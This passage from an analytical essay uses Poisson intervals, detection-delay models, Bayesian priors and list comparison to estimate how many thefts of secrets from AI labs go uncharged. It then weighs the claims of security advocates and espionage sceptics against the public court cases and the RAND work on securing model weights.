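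For three events, the table in McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives an exact 95 per cent interval of 0.62 to 8.77 for the mean. If the mean were 0.62, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more charges, and if it were 8.77, the chance of three or fewer would be the same. Public health officials have the same problem with rare deaths, and the State of Indiana's *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* gives the limits as multipliers. For three events, they range from about a fifth of the observed number to nearly three times it.

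Dividing both limits by p turns them into a range for M:

- if p is 50 per cent, M is between 1.2 and 17.5
- if p is 10 per cent, M is between 6.2 and 87.7
- if p is 1 per cent, M is between 62 and 877

Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compares several ways of calculating such intervals and recommends this one, but only for describing the data. If we could repeat the five years many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true mean at least 95 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the mean is between 0.62 and 8.77, because that probability also depends on what one believed before seeing the data.

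### One charge, or none

Three is a generous count. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the defendants in the Iran case as engineers who got jobs working on mobile computer processors and allegedly took secrets about processor security and cryptography, among other technologies. That sounds more like phones than the data centres where Google trains Gemini, so the case probably belongs with the chip makers. Without it and the alleged attempt at OpenAI, only Linwei Ding's theft remains. A strict count that includes only proven state-directed thefts would be zero.

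The table shows the 95 per cent range for M at each count.

| p | No charges | One charge | Two charges | Three charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0–7.4 | 0.05–11 | 0.5–14 | 1.2–17.5 |
| 30% | 0–12 | 0.08–19 | 0.8–24 | 2.1–29 |
| 10% | 0–37 | 0.3–56 | 2.4–72 | 6.2–87.7 |
| 3% | 0–123 | 0.8–186 | 8–241 | 21–292 |
| 1% | 0–369 | 2.5–557 | 24–722 | 62–877 |
| 0.1% | 0–3,690 | 25–5,570 | 242–7,220 | 619–8,770 |

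M is a long-run mean, so it can be lower than the actual number of thefts. If one theft has been proven, the real total is at least one, even where the table's lower limit is 0.3.

The upper limit depends far more on p than on the number of charges. Going from no charges to three raises it by a factor of 2.4, while lowering p from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises it by a factor of 500. Including or excluding a borderline case therefore makes little difference to the upper limit.

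Most of the uncertainty would remain even if there were many more prosecutions. With 30 charges, the interval for pM would be 20.2 to 42.8, with an upper limit only about twice the lower one. But M could be 40 if p were 50 per cent, or more than 4,000 if p were 1 per cent.

A charge alone doesn't put a theft in the strict count, so the column for no charges needs care when applied to that count. If prosecutors could prove government direction in only half of the state-directed thefts they charged, a p of 1 per cent would fall to 0.5 per cent, and the upper limit would double from 369 to 738.

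### Charges that are still to come

Some thefts that will lead to charges have not done so yet. Ding began copying files in May 2022, and police arrested him about 22 months later, in March 2024, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

Suppose 22 months is the average gap and the gaps follow an exponential distribution, which means that a case that is still hidden has the same chance of becoming public in every month. A theft committed u months ago has then become public with probability 1 − e^(−u/22), provided that it will ever lead to a charge. Averaging this over a steady run of thefts lasting T months, with an average delay of d months, gives

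share visible at the end = 1 − (d ÷ T) × (1 − e^(−T/d))

For d = 22 and T = 60, the share is about 66 per cent, so three visible charges would correspond to about 4.6 eventual ones. With p at 10 per cent, the range for M would rise from 6.2–87.7 to 9.4–133.

One case doesn't establish an average, and the other two cases have very different delays. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates the recorder's installation to about 28 September and the arrest to 9 October, 11 days later. In the Iran case, Google's security systems detected one engineer's activity in August 2023, but the indictment came 30 months later, in February 2026. The copying must have begun before it was detected. If the average delay were six months, 90 per cent of the eventual charges would be visible after five years, compared with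 51 per cent if it were three years.

The gaps in known cases are probably shorter than average, because cases with long gaps are less likely to be public yet. If the true average were 22 months, the cases public by the end of the five years would have an average gap of about 13 months.

The estimate also depends on assuming a steady rate of theft. AI labs have grown quickly and their secrets have become more valuable, so thefts may have become more frequent. If thefts doubled every year, a larger share would be recent, and only about 42 per cent of the eventual charges would be visible.

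### Ten insiders and fifty state operations

The estimate so far assumes that every theft has the same p. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that this kind of assumption can bias the estimated total "in arbitrary ways" when some members of a population are easier to find than others.

Suppose that over the past five years careless insiders committed ten thefts, each with a 30 per cent chance of leading to a charge, and that there were no other thefts. Ignoring delays, the expected number of charges is 10 × 0.3 = 3. A second hypothesis adds 50 thefts by foreign intelligence services, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a charge. That makes six times as many thefts, but the expected number of charges rises only to 3.5.

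| | Ten insiders | Ten insiders and fifty state operations |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 10 | 60 |
| Expected charges | 3 | 3.5 |
| Chance of exactly three charges | 22.4% | 21.6% |

Three charges favour the first hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 (22.4 ÷ 21.6), which would raise its probability from 50 to 51 per cent for someone who began with even odds. If p for insiders is 10 per cent, the two hypotheses predict 1 and 1.5 charges. A single charge then gives a ratio of 1.10, which is hardly more informative.

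Using one p for every theft could make the estimate too low or too high. Under the second hypothesis, there are 60 thefts and 3.5 expected charges. Dividing 3.5 by 30 per cent gives an estimate of about 12 thefts, and dividing it by 1 per cent gives 350.

Knowing what kind of thief each defendant was helps somewhat. If all three were clearly insiders acting for themselves, the ratio rises, but only to 1.65, because under the second hypothesis there was a 61 per cent chance that none of the 50 state operations would lead to a charge. A defendant who works for a foreign intelligence service may also look like someone acting alone, so prosecutors could have charged a state's thief without knowing it.

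### A range for each kind of thief

A better estimate treats the two kinds separately. The next table is based on the assumptions that no public charge concerns an intelligence service and that 66 per cent of eventual charges are visible. It uses the values of p borrowed from other fields and lists Ding as a careless insider because he copied files in bulk.

| Kind of thief | Visible charges | p | Simple estimate of thefts in five years | Upper 95% limit |
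|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless insider | 1 | 30% | 5 | 28 |
| Careless insider | 1 | 10% | 15 | 85 |
| Careless insider | 1 | 3% | 51 | 280 |
| Intelligence service | 0 | 5% | 0 | 110 |
| Intelligence service | 0 | 1% | 0 | 560 |
| Intelligence service | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 5,600 |

The simple estimate is the number of charges divided by p and by 0.66. For insiders it is between 5 and about 50, though totals of up to 280 are compatible with the one known case. For intelligence services it is zero whatever the value of p, simply because there are no charges to divide. The upper limits for the services are high because such thefts so rarely lead to charges, and they are not evidence that the thefts took place.

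The table leaves out employees who memorise a method or photograph a few pages for their own benefit. If their p is as low as an intelligence service's, they could far outnumber the bulk copiers without noticeably changing the number of charges.

### What the charges do to beliefs about p

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the charges, and updates it. Someone with no idea of the scale of the problem might think M is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. A prior proportional to 1/M expresses this. *Posterior consistency for n in the binomial (n, p) problem* (Schneider, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues, 2018) describes an equivalent prior that the statistician Adrian Raftery proposed in 1988 for estimating a total when the chance of seeing each member is unknown.

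To find how well a given p explains k charges, we average the Poisson formula over all values of M, weighted by 1/M:

∫ e^(−pM) × (pM)^k ÷ k! × dM ÷ M = 1 ÷ k

The substitution u = pM removes p from the integral, so the integral has the same value for every p. If the prior beliefs about p and M are independent, the charges therefore do not change beliefs about p. Suppose a reader thinks p is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. After three charges, the reader still gives each value a probability of 50 per cent, but now expects about 30 thefts if p is 10 per cent and about 300 if it is 1 per cent.

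(The result requires at least one charge. With none, the integral is infinite, because the prior gives unlimited weight to values of M close to zero.)

Other priors do change beliefs about p, but not always for good reasons. Treating every value of M as equally likely, which may seem more neutral, favours low values of p. The integral is then 1/p, so the odds that p is 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent rise tenfold, and the reader who started at 50 per cent for each would now be 91 per cent sure of the lower value. This happens whether there were three charges or thirty, because the prior puts almost all its weight on enormous totals. If every total up to a million is equally likely, there is a 90 per cent chance that the total exceeds 100,000.

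A reader who is confident about M will learn a great deal about p from the prosecutions. For a reader certain that there were about ten thefts, three charges favour a p of 10 per cent over 1 per cent by a factor of about 400. For a reader certain that there were about 300, they overwhelmingly favour 1 per cent. Both readers could sincerely call the prosecutions strong evidence about how often thieves get caught, but their conclusions depend on the number of thefts they assumed.

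### Limits from the number of labs and staff

Some totals are impossible or very unlikely, and ruling them out also makes the lowest values of p less plausible. Stoner and colleagues did something similar for tuberculosis in Brazil, using a prior that made more than a million cases unlikely.

The number of labs does not by itself limit the number of thefts, since many people can steal from the same lab. But one group that takes material from one lab counts as a single theft, however often it returns. If 20 state hacking groups could each break into any of ten labs, they could commit at most 200 thefts, far below the 5,600 in the table. Even if every group had stolen from every lab, with a p of 0.1 per cent we would expect only 0.2 charges, and the chance of none would be 82 per cent. The absence of charges would then be almost no evidence about how many labs the groups had entered.

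The number of people with access to secrets limits the number of insider thefts. Suppose 10,000 people had access across all the labs over five years, an invented figure, and 1 per cent of them stole files in bulk. That would mean 100 thefts if each acted alone. With p at 10 per cent and 66 per cent of the eventual charges visible, we would expect to have seen between six and seven charges by now. The chance of seeing no more than one would be about 1 per cent. So if Ding's is the only case of this kind, either fewer than 1 per cent of the people with access stole files in bulk or p is well below 10 per cent.

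A limit on M also changes the Bayesian result. With the 1/M prior cut off at 100 thefts, one charge favours a p of 10 per cent over a p of 0.1 per cent by a factor of about ten, because at 0.1 per cent even 100 thefts would probably have produced no charges. The result is only as reliable as the limit, so it would be much better to base the limit on real figures for staff with access than on invented ones.

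### Data that would identify p

Waiting for more cases is a slow way to learn p. Schneider and colleagues discuss a simpler problem in which someone repeatedly counts the same group and has the same probability of seeing each member. The highest count will eventually equal the size of the group. But if there are ten members and the chance of seeing each one is 10 per cent, it takes about 424 counts to have an even chance of seeing five or more at once.

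Patterns over time don't solve the problem either. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate what share of infections doctors report by looking at how each week's cases depend on the previous week's. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) points out that these estimates require the right model of that dependence. There is no established model of how one theft from an AI lab leads to another, and three cases would be far too few to test one.

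Comparing overlapping lists is more promising. Suppose the labs' own records contain 20 thefts, the FBI's files contain 10, and 5 thefts are in both. The FBI's files then contain a quarter of the thefts in the labs' records. If they also contain a quarter of the thefts missing from the labs' records, the total is 40.

That last assumption is doubtful, because the FBI learns of many thefts from the labs. If a theft on one list is more likely to be on the other, the true total is higher than 40. A theft that leaves no trace may have no chance of appearing on either list. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) use such methods to estimate civilian deaths in the Kosovo war. They show that every estimate of this kind depends on an assumption that the lists cannot test, and they argue that researchers who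 can't justify one should publish no estimate. By that standard, nobody should quote a single figure for thefts from AI labs. A table that gives a separate range for each p is easier to defend, because readers can see the assumption.

Labs could also record how many independent routes led them to each theft. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) applies this idea to problems that residents report to a public agency. Once a first report shows that a problem exists, the number of duplicates indicates how readily people report it. At a lab, the routes might be monitoring software, a colleague's suspicion and a warning from the FBI. If a lab knows of ten thefts, and discovered nine by one route and one by two, the estimate under a Poisson model is that it notices about 18 per cent of all thefts. If it discovered five by one route and five by two, the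 estimate is about 58 per cent. Investigators would have to keep looking for other routes after the first discovery, and the estimated share would be too high if some thefts are much harder to notice than others.

The most direct way to estimate what share of thefts a lab detects is to stage some. A lab could ask 50 trusted employees to copy harmless files in various ways, without warning the security team, and count how many the team catches. If it caught 20, the estimated detection rate for thefts like those would be 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 26 to 55 per cent. This would replace a figure borrowed from corporate fraud with a measurement, but only for detection, the first stage between a theft and a charge. The test would be less informative about thefts by foreign intelligence services, because the lab would have to guess how they operate.

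## How far the inferences of advocates and sceptics hold

Advocates of tighter security at AI labs and sceptics of the espionage threat mostly agree about what is in the court files but disagree about what follows from them. Both sides have arguments that are sound up to a point. Most of these arguments fail at the same step, which is inferring how many thefts took place from what could happen or from what nobody has seen.

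### The tip of which iceberg?

The best-known case for tighter security is *Lock down the labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness, which former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He calls Ding's theft "probably just the tip of the iceberg". He argues that Google probably has the best security of any AI lab, yet Ding got past it with a simple trick. He thinks Google caught Ding only because Ding was careless in other ways, such as starting a company in China, which made people suspicious.

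This is a fair reading of the case, and it supports the claim that some thefts go unnoticed, but it can't show how many. Every thief a lab catches did something that gave him away, so Ding's mistakes would look the same whether he was the only thief or one of a hundred. The iceberg metaphor also implies a known ratio, with about nine tenths under water, but the hidden share of thefts could be 50 per cent or 99.9 per cent.

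If the hidden thefts resemble Ding's, they are the work of engineers with plans for a start-up, and regular reviews of download logs would catch many of them. Aschenbrenner's remedies are mostly meant to stop intelligence services. He wants data centres to be guarded like military bases and disconnected from outside networks, and researchers to work in rooms built for classified information. To justify these measures he needs evidence about intelligence services, and Ding's case provides hardly any.

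The August 2026 ruling in Ding's case weakens some advocates' claims more than others. Aschenbrenner wrote two years before the ruling and did not rely on an espionage conviction. In November 2025, ITIF wrote only that a Google employee had applied to a Chinese talent programme and founded a company in China, which is still accurate.

The ruling more seriously undermines *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Four days after the verdict, Burnham wrote that Ding had stolen technology "on behalf of the Chinese government". He thought the conviction might be a turning point, because prosecutors often struggle to prove intent to benefit Beijing. The judge later threw out the espionage counts for lack of that proof, and FDD doesn't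 appear to have corrected the brief.

### Valuable and weakly guarded

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the boldest claim, writing in March 2024 that he assumed "all such American AI labs are fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. He cited no incident, but argued that theft would be easy because spies could, for instance, bribe cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops.

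The context makes the remark weaker still. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that he was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen wrote that OpenAI must be nationalised, then explained that he didn't want the government to intervene and was mainly mocking the case for secrecy. In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he called a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment". Sputnik took Americans by surprise, but a strong Chinese model shouldn't surprise anyone who believes that China copies every American lab's code each night. (He may have meant only that Americans should respond as they did to Sputnik.)

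Others have since made similar claims. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated the labs. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported in October that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was 90 per cent sure there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A claim like Coxon's can be true with very few spies. Suppose the two labs have 5,000 employees in total, an invented figure, and each employee has a 1 in 2,000 chance of spying for China. The chance of at least one spy is then 92 per cent, but the expected number is only 2.5. This calculation doesn't show whether any spies have taken anything important.

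A weakly guarded lab loses its secrets only if someone makes a serious attempt to steal them and succeeds. The most careful public work on the chance of success is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. With the experts' help, it scored each method from 1 to 5 for attackers at five levels of skill and resources.

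The scores are rough estimates of the chance that one operation would succeed against a hypothetical average technology company with only basic security. They do not measure how often labs lose their weights, though people sometimes cite them that way. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. If a theft takes five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole operation has only a 33 per cent chance.

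Repeated attempts favour the attacker. If five independent operations each have a 33 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86 per cent. The number of serious attempts therefore matters as much as the quality of the security, and RAND doesn't estimate that number. The researchers do write that even the most advanced states rarely run their best-resourced operations. They also report that, according to many of the national security experts they interviewed, the vast majority of such operations never became public. This is second-hand evidence, not specific to AI, that p, the probability of a public charge, is low.

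### How much China has wanted to steal

Advocates disagree about how hard China has tried. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that its leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI (AI that could do most human intellectual work), and so were not making their most extreme efforts. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads, which Aschenbrenner quotes with approval.

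Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He said Chinese companies were competing to spread cheap models that were good enough for most purposes, while American companies competed to build the most capable ones. He added that Chinese officials had reason to distrust foreign models, which might contain hidden triggers.

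Lohn thinks this is changing because the best models have become useful for hacking. Anthropic had not made its model Mythos generally available, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. Labs had also used AI to find thousands of unfixed software flaws, and a list of those is worth stealing in itself. If Lohn is right, the sceptics could be correct about 2023 and the advocates about 2027.

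*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts. This is a sign of interest, but it was an attempt on people around the labs, not a theft from one. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from American intelligence agencies. The recruitment shows that the labs take the threat seriously, but they would do the same whether they had discovered a theft or only feared one.

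### China's record in other industries

An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks (2025) cites "extensive evidence" of persistent Chinese efforts to steal from companies, including those building frontier models. ITIF's paper reviews much of this evidence case by case, including some cases relevant to AI labs. In 2010 Google announced that hackers from China had stolen part of its source code in an attack that also targeted several dozen other companies. Three later cases concerned Apple's self-driving car project, and one of the defendants pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2022.

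The same record shows how long a theft can stay hidden. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and later Boeing, offered his services to a Chinese institute as early as 1979. The FBI searched his house in 2006 and found more than 250,000 pages of documents from his employers and other defence contractors. Avago, a maker of wireless components, learned that its designs had been stolen only when a manager visited a former employee's laboratory in Tianjin and recognised the company's technology.

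Given these cases, Chinese attempts to steal secrets from AI labs are very likely. The cases are less useful for estimating how many attempts succeeded, because ITIF lists thefts and has no comparable list of technologies that China bought, licensed or developed itself. Many of the stolen secrets also differed from those of an AI lab. A process for making white pigment was still worth stealing after half a century, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some AI methods give an advantage for only weeks before others discover them. A stolen AI method is of little use without enough chips, data and engineers. However, a spy can pass on some AI methods in one conversation, which is hardly possible with the plans for a chemical plant.

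It is also hard to tell how much of the record the Chinese state directed. ITIF calls Huawei "a de facto intelligence service", citing an alleged scheme that paid employees bonuses for competitors' confidential information. But a company could run such a scheme for its own profit, even in a country whose government also steals. Sisak and Neumeister report that Huawei's lawyer called the company's acquittal on the racketeering charge a "profound rejection" of the US government's story.

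### Nowrasteh's count of convicted spies

Alex Nowrasteh, the most quantitative sceptic, studied espionage convictions for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He identified 1,485 people convicted of espionage or related offences on American soil between 1990 and 2019, or about 1 in 6.5 million residents a year. Of these, 184 were born in China, or about 1 in 404,000 Chinese-born residents a year.

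In two thirds of the cases against people born in China, the target was economic secrets or intellectual property, and Nowrasteh thinks these cases rarely affected national security. One concerned a coating for the inside of Coca-Cola cans. He concludes that the evidence doesn't justify the government's rhetoric about China, and challenges those who disagree to publish their own work.

The challenge is reasonable, since hardly any advocate has published a count with a method. But Nowrasteh counted convictions, not acts of espionage. He left out people who hacked American computers from abroad, and they may be the main threat to model weights. His data end more than two years before Ding began copying files. His rates are also averages over whole populations, and most people have no valuable secrets to steal.

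His figures can also support the other side. People born in China were about 16 times as likely as the average resident to have such a conviction (6.5 million divided by 404,000). Some of that difference may come from closer scrutiny, the problem Kim's study of prosecutions raised, so it doesn't measure how much more often they spied.

The gap between Nowrasteh's rate and Coxon's 90 per cent is mostly a disagreement about p. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that the labs employed 1,000 people born in China for five years. At Nowrasteh's rate, we would expect 0.012 convictions (5,000 ÷ 404,000). If only 1 per cent of spies are convicted, the expected number of spies is 100 times higher, about 1.2, and the chance of at least one is 71 per cent. This calculation applies the same rate to lab employees as to everyone else, although foreign services are presumably keener to recruit people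 with access to frontier models.

### Short scrutiny and failed cases

Sceptics also point out that years of scrutiny have produced few cases, but for AI labs there have not been many such years. Aschenbrenner notes that labs published nearly all their methods until a couple of years before he wrote, so there was much less to steal. Espionage can also take a long time to come to light, as in Chung's case, which took 27 years.

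The failure to prove that Ding meant to benefit China is good evidence about Ding but weak evidence about anyone else. The collapse of the case over DuPont's pigment process is likewise weak evidence about people outside that case. Sceptics can cite it and advocates can cite Huawei's conviction, but both cases concern old events in other industries.

### Budgets, lobbying and self-fulfilling warnings

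Sceptics also argue that warnings about espionage serve the people who issue them. This argument has some merit. Andreessen was arguing against closed AI development, FDD wants more money for enforcement, and American labs that accuse Chinese rivals of distillation would benefit from restrictions on those rivals. But sceptics have interests too. The Cato Institute has long argued for freer immigration, which is harder to defend when people fear foreign spies.

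If an organisation has an interest in raising the alarm, its warning is weaker evidence of a threat, but not evidence against one. Suppose it would issue a warning with a probability of 90 per cent when the threat is serious and 75 per cent when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so the warning only slightly raises the probability that the threat is serious.

Admissions that hurt the speaker are better evidence, because a company gains nothing by exaggerating its own weakness. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2024 that its protection of model weights was at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The admission supports the claim that labs were poorly guarded at the time, but not that anyone had stolen from them.

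The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) is a rare critique that deals directly with AI. It argues that presenting AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. For example, if Chinese officials come to believe that AI will decide the next war, they have more reason to steal from American labs. This may well be true, but it is an argument about the effects of Aschenbrenner's warning, and he could be right about every theft and still make matters worse by the way he writes about them. Nobody seems to have published a sceptical estimate of thefts from AI labs to compare with the advocates' claims.

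### When silence is evidence

Both sides argue from silence. Sceptics say that if theft were common, we would have heard about it, and advocates reply that good spies leave no trace. Which side is right depends on how likely a given kind of theft is to become public.

ITIF gives an example of this difficulty. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments would not steal business secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye counted 60 intrusions by Chinese groups in early 2013 but fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that "absence of evidence is not the same thing as evidence of absence", since the hackers might have become stealthier. Later American indictments described Chinese hacking campaigns that continued until 2018.

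Segal's caution was wise but is too strong as a general rule. Absence of evidence counts against the claim that a theft occurred if the theft would probably have left evidence that someone would have found.

Suppose careless insiders had committed 20 thefts, each with a 30 per cent chance of leading to a public charge by now. We would expect six charges, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be below 2 per cent. The short list of prosecutions is therefore strong evidence against the combination of 20 thefts and a 30 per cent chance of a charge. If an intelligence service had committed 20 thefts, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a charge, there would be an 82 per cent chance of no charges. Seeing none would then favour no thefts over 20 by a ratio of only 1.2.

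RAND mentions one known case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked permanently. They involved Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both became known because the weights appeared online. An activist who stole weights might well publish them, and a criminal might demand a ransom, so the absence of further leaks is fairly good evidence that such people have seldom succeeded. It is weaker evidence about intelligence services, which would keep the files to themselves.

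The more theft is alleged, the more a lack of public evidence counts against the claim. About 1,000 nights passed between Andreessen's remark and December 2026. If China had copied five labs' files every night, and each download had a one in a thousand chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be less than 1 per cent (0.999^5,000). This calculation assumes that the downloads are independent, which they would not be, since a well-hidden device might go unnoticed for years. Even so, the lack of evidence makes nightly theft less plausible than occasional theft.

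Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. A sceptic can argue that China would not be behind at all if it had stolen the weights. An advocate can argue that without stolen methods it would be years behind, and Aschenbrenner did expect American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets.

The gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence for or against theft. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, so they could lag even if they had every American method. They could also stay close without stealing anything, through published research, their own work and distillation. The persistent lag does count against the claim that Chinese companies regularly release stolen copies of the latest American models, but it isn't evidence about whether a spy agency privately uses a stolen copy for hacking.

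More specific evidence would be more informative, such as a Chinese model that reproduces an unpublished American technique, including its mistakes. Avago's manager saw the equivalent in Tianjin.

Aschenbrenner also forecast in June 2024 that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP". The longer deadline passed in June 2026, and no public case shows that such a leak took place. But he believed that such leaks were easy and that nobody would notice them, so he would not have expected a public case, and the lack of one is little evidence for or against his forecast. It would have been more useful to forecast something observable, such as how many labs would disclose an intrusion by a certain date.

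### A theft that happens once a century

Security can be worth its cost even if theft is rare. The figures below are invented, and concern one lab.

| | Insider copies files | Foreign state copies the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected thefts a year | 2 | 0.01 |
| Loss from each theft | $5 million | $20 billion |
| Expected loss a year | $10 million | $200 million |

Suppose a security programme costs $60 million a year and halves the chance that a state copies the weights. If this avoids losses averaging $100 million a year, the programme is worth buying. Suppose also that, even without the programme, there is a 90 per cent chance that a decade passes without such a theft. A sceptic could not then conclude from a quiet decade that the money was wasted.

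Frequency still matters, because the programme breaks even only if the yearly chance is at least 0.6 per cent ($60 million ÷ (0.5 × $20 billion)). At 0.1 per cent, it would save $10 million a year and cost $60 million. Advocates sometimes avoid this calculation by treating the loss as almost unlimited. Aschenbrenner writes that the secrets will determine the outcome of a third world war, and that assumption would justify nearly any expense. A lab has to put some limit on the loss to choose between measures.

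He makes a more careful argument about speed. If security slows American labs by 10 per cent, he says, it's better to keep 90 per cent of their progress as a national advantage than to keep none because China steals everything. But this assumes China would otherwise steal everything, and how much it would steal is in dispute. If perfect security slows progress by a tenth, it is worthwhile only when more than a tenth of the advantage would otherwise leak. If security only halves the leaks, that threshold rises to about 18 per cent.

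Aschenbrenner has a stronger case when he says that a lab's interests differ from the country's. A lab pays the full cost of security but bears only part of the loss if a foreign state gets its model. This supports rules that apply to every lab. Lohn proposes specific federal security standards for large AI companies, or at least a duty to report breaches. Mandatory reporting would also help settle the dispute over how often theft occurs, because labs would have to disclose thefts they now keep quiet.

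### Measures aimed at a nationality

Some advocates use the claim that labs are vulnerable to argue about who should work in them. Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* (2026) notes that many leading AI researchers come from China and argues that Beijing must have placed agents among them. It denies that every Chinese-born engineer is a spy and proposes background checks and tighter limits on access, but it also asks for "more American-born talent". ITIF wants the government to reject visa applications from students of Chinese universities that it links to past thefts.

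The expected-loss argument doesn't support excluding a group of people. Limits on who can copy the weights work against any thief, so a lab can justify them without knowing who the thief is likely to be. To justify excluding a group, it needs to know how much theft the exclusion would prevent and what harm it would do.

In the earlier example with 1,000 employees born in China, we expected about 1.2 spies over five years. Dismissing all 1,000 would remove more than 800 innocent people for each spy. It would also miss spies born outside China. Of the 276 people in Nowrasteh's data who spied for China, 38 per cent were born elsewhere, including 24 per cent in the United States. A foreign intelligence service that could no longer place Chinese-born engineers would presumably recruit more people born elsewhere. A rule about Chinese-born staff would also be irrelevant to the other two criminal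 cases on the list of public cases, neither of which has an alleged link to China.

Evidence for a rule based on nationality would have to show that nationality still predicts theft when investigators examine everyone equally, and that it is a better predictor than access, debts, undisclosed jobs or unusual downloads. No public data on AI labs show this. Lohn, who wants much stricter security, also wants the United States to attract and keep more foreign researchers, because people who feel unwelcome may take their knowledge back to China.

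### Claims and what the evidence allows

| Common claim | Evidence it needs | Wording that present evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Ding is the tip of the iceberg." | The share of such thefts that labs detect, for example from staged thefts or old logs | Other insiders have probably copied files unnoticed, but nobody knows how many. |
| "Ding stole for the Chinese government." | Proof of his intent, or of a government's direction | A jury convicted Ding of trade secret theft. The judge acquitted him of economic espionage, and he is appealing. |
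| "China has penetrated every frontier lab." | Forensic evidence, or independently confirmed intelligence, about each lab | Frontier labs are likely targets and some have had weak security. No public case proves a state-directed theft from any of them. |
| "Chinese models are so good that China must have stolen the methods." | A model that reproduces unpublished techniques, or records of a transfer | Research, hiring, distillation and theft could all have contributed, in unknown proportions. |
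| "Chinese models lag, so China can't have stolen much." | Evidence that a thief with the same methods would have caught up | The lag makes it unlikely that Chinese companies regularly release stolen copies of the latest models. |
| "There are so few charges that the threat is exaggerated." | Evidence that most thefts of the relevant kind lead to charges | Few charges make very frequent theft by careless insiders unlikely. They are weak evidence about intelligence services. |
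| "Only 1 in 404,000 Chinese-born residents a year is a spy." | An estimate of how many spies are never convicted | That was the yearly rate of convictions for espionage and related offences from 1990 to 2019. |
| "The warnings are just lobbying." | Evidence that well-informed people with nothing to gain disagree with them | Many of those who warn have something to gain, so their warnings alone are weak evidence. |
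| "Theft is rare, so strong security is a waste." | A low estimate of the expected loss, not just of the frequency | Strong security may be worthwhile if a single theft would be costly enough. |
| "Labs should restrict Chinese staff." | Proof that nationality predicts theft under equal scrutiny, and that a restriction would prevent more harm than it causes | Labs can justify controls on access for all staff. No public evidence from AI labs supports a rule based on nationality. |
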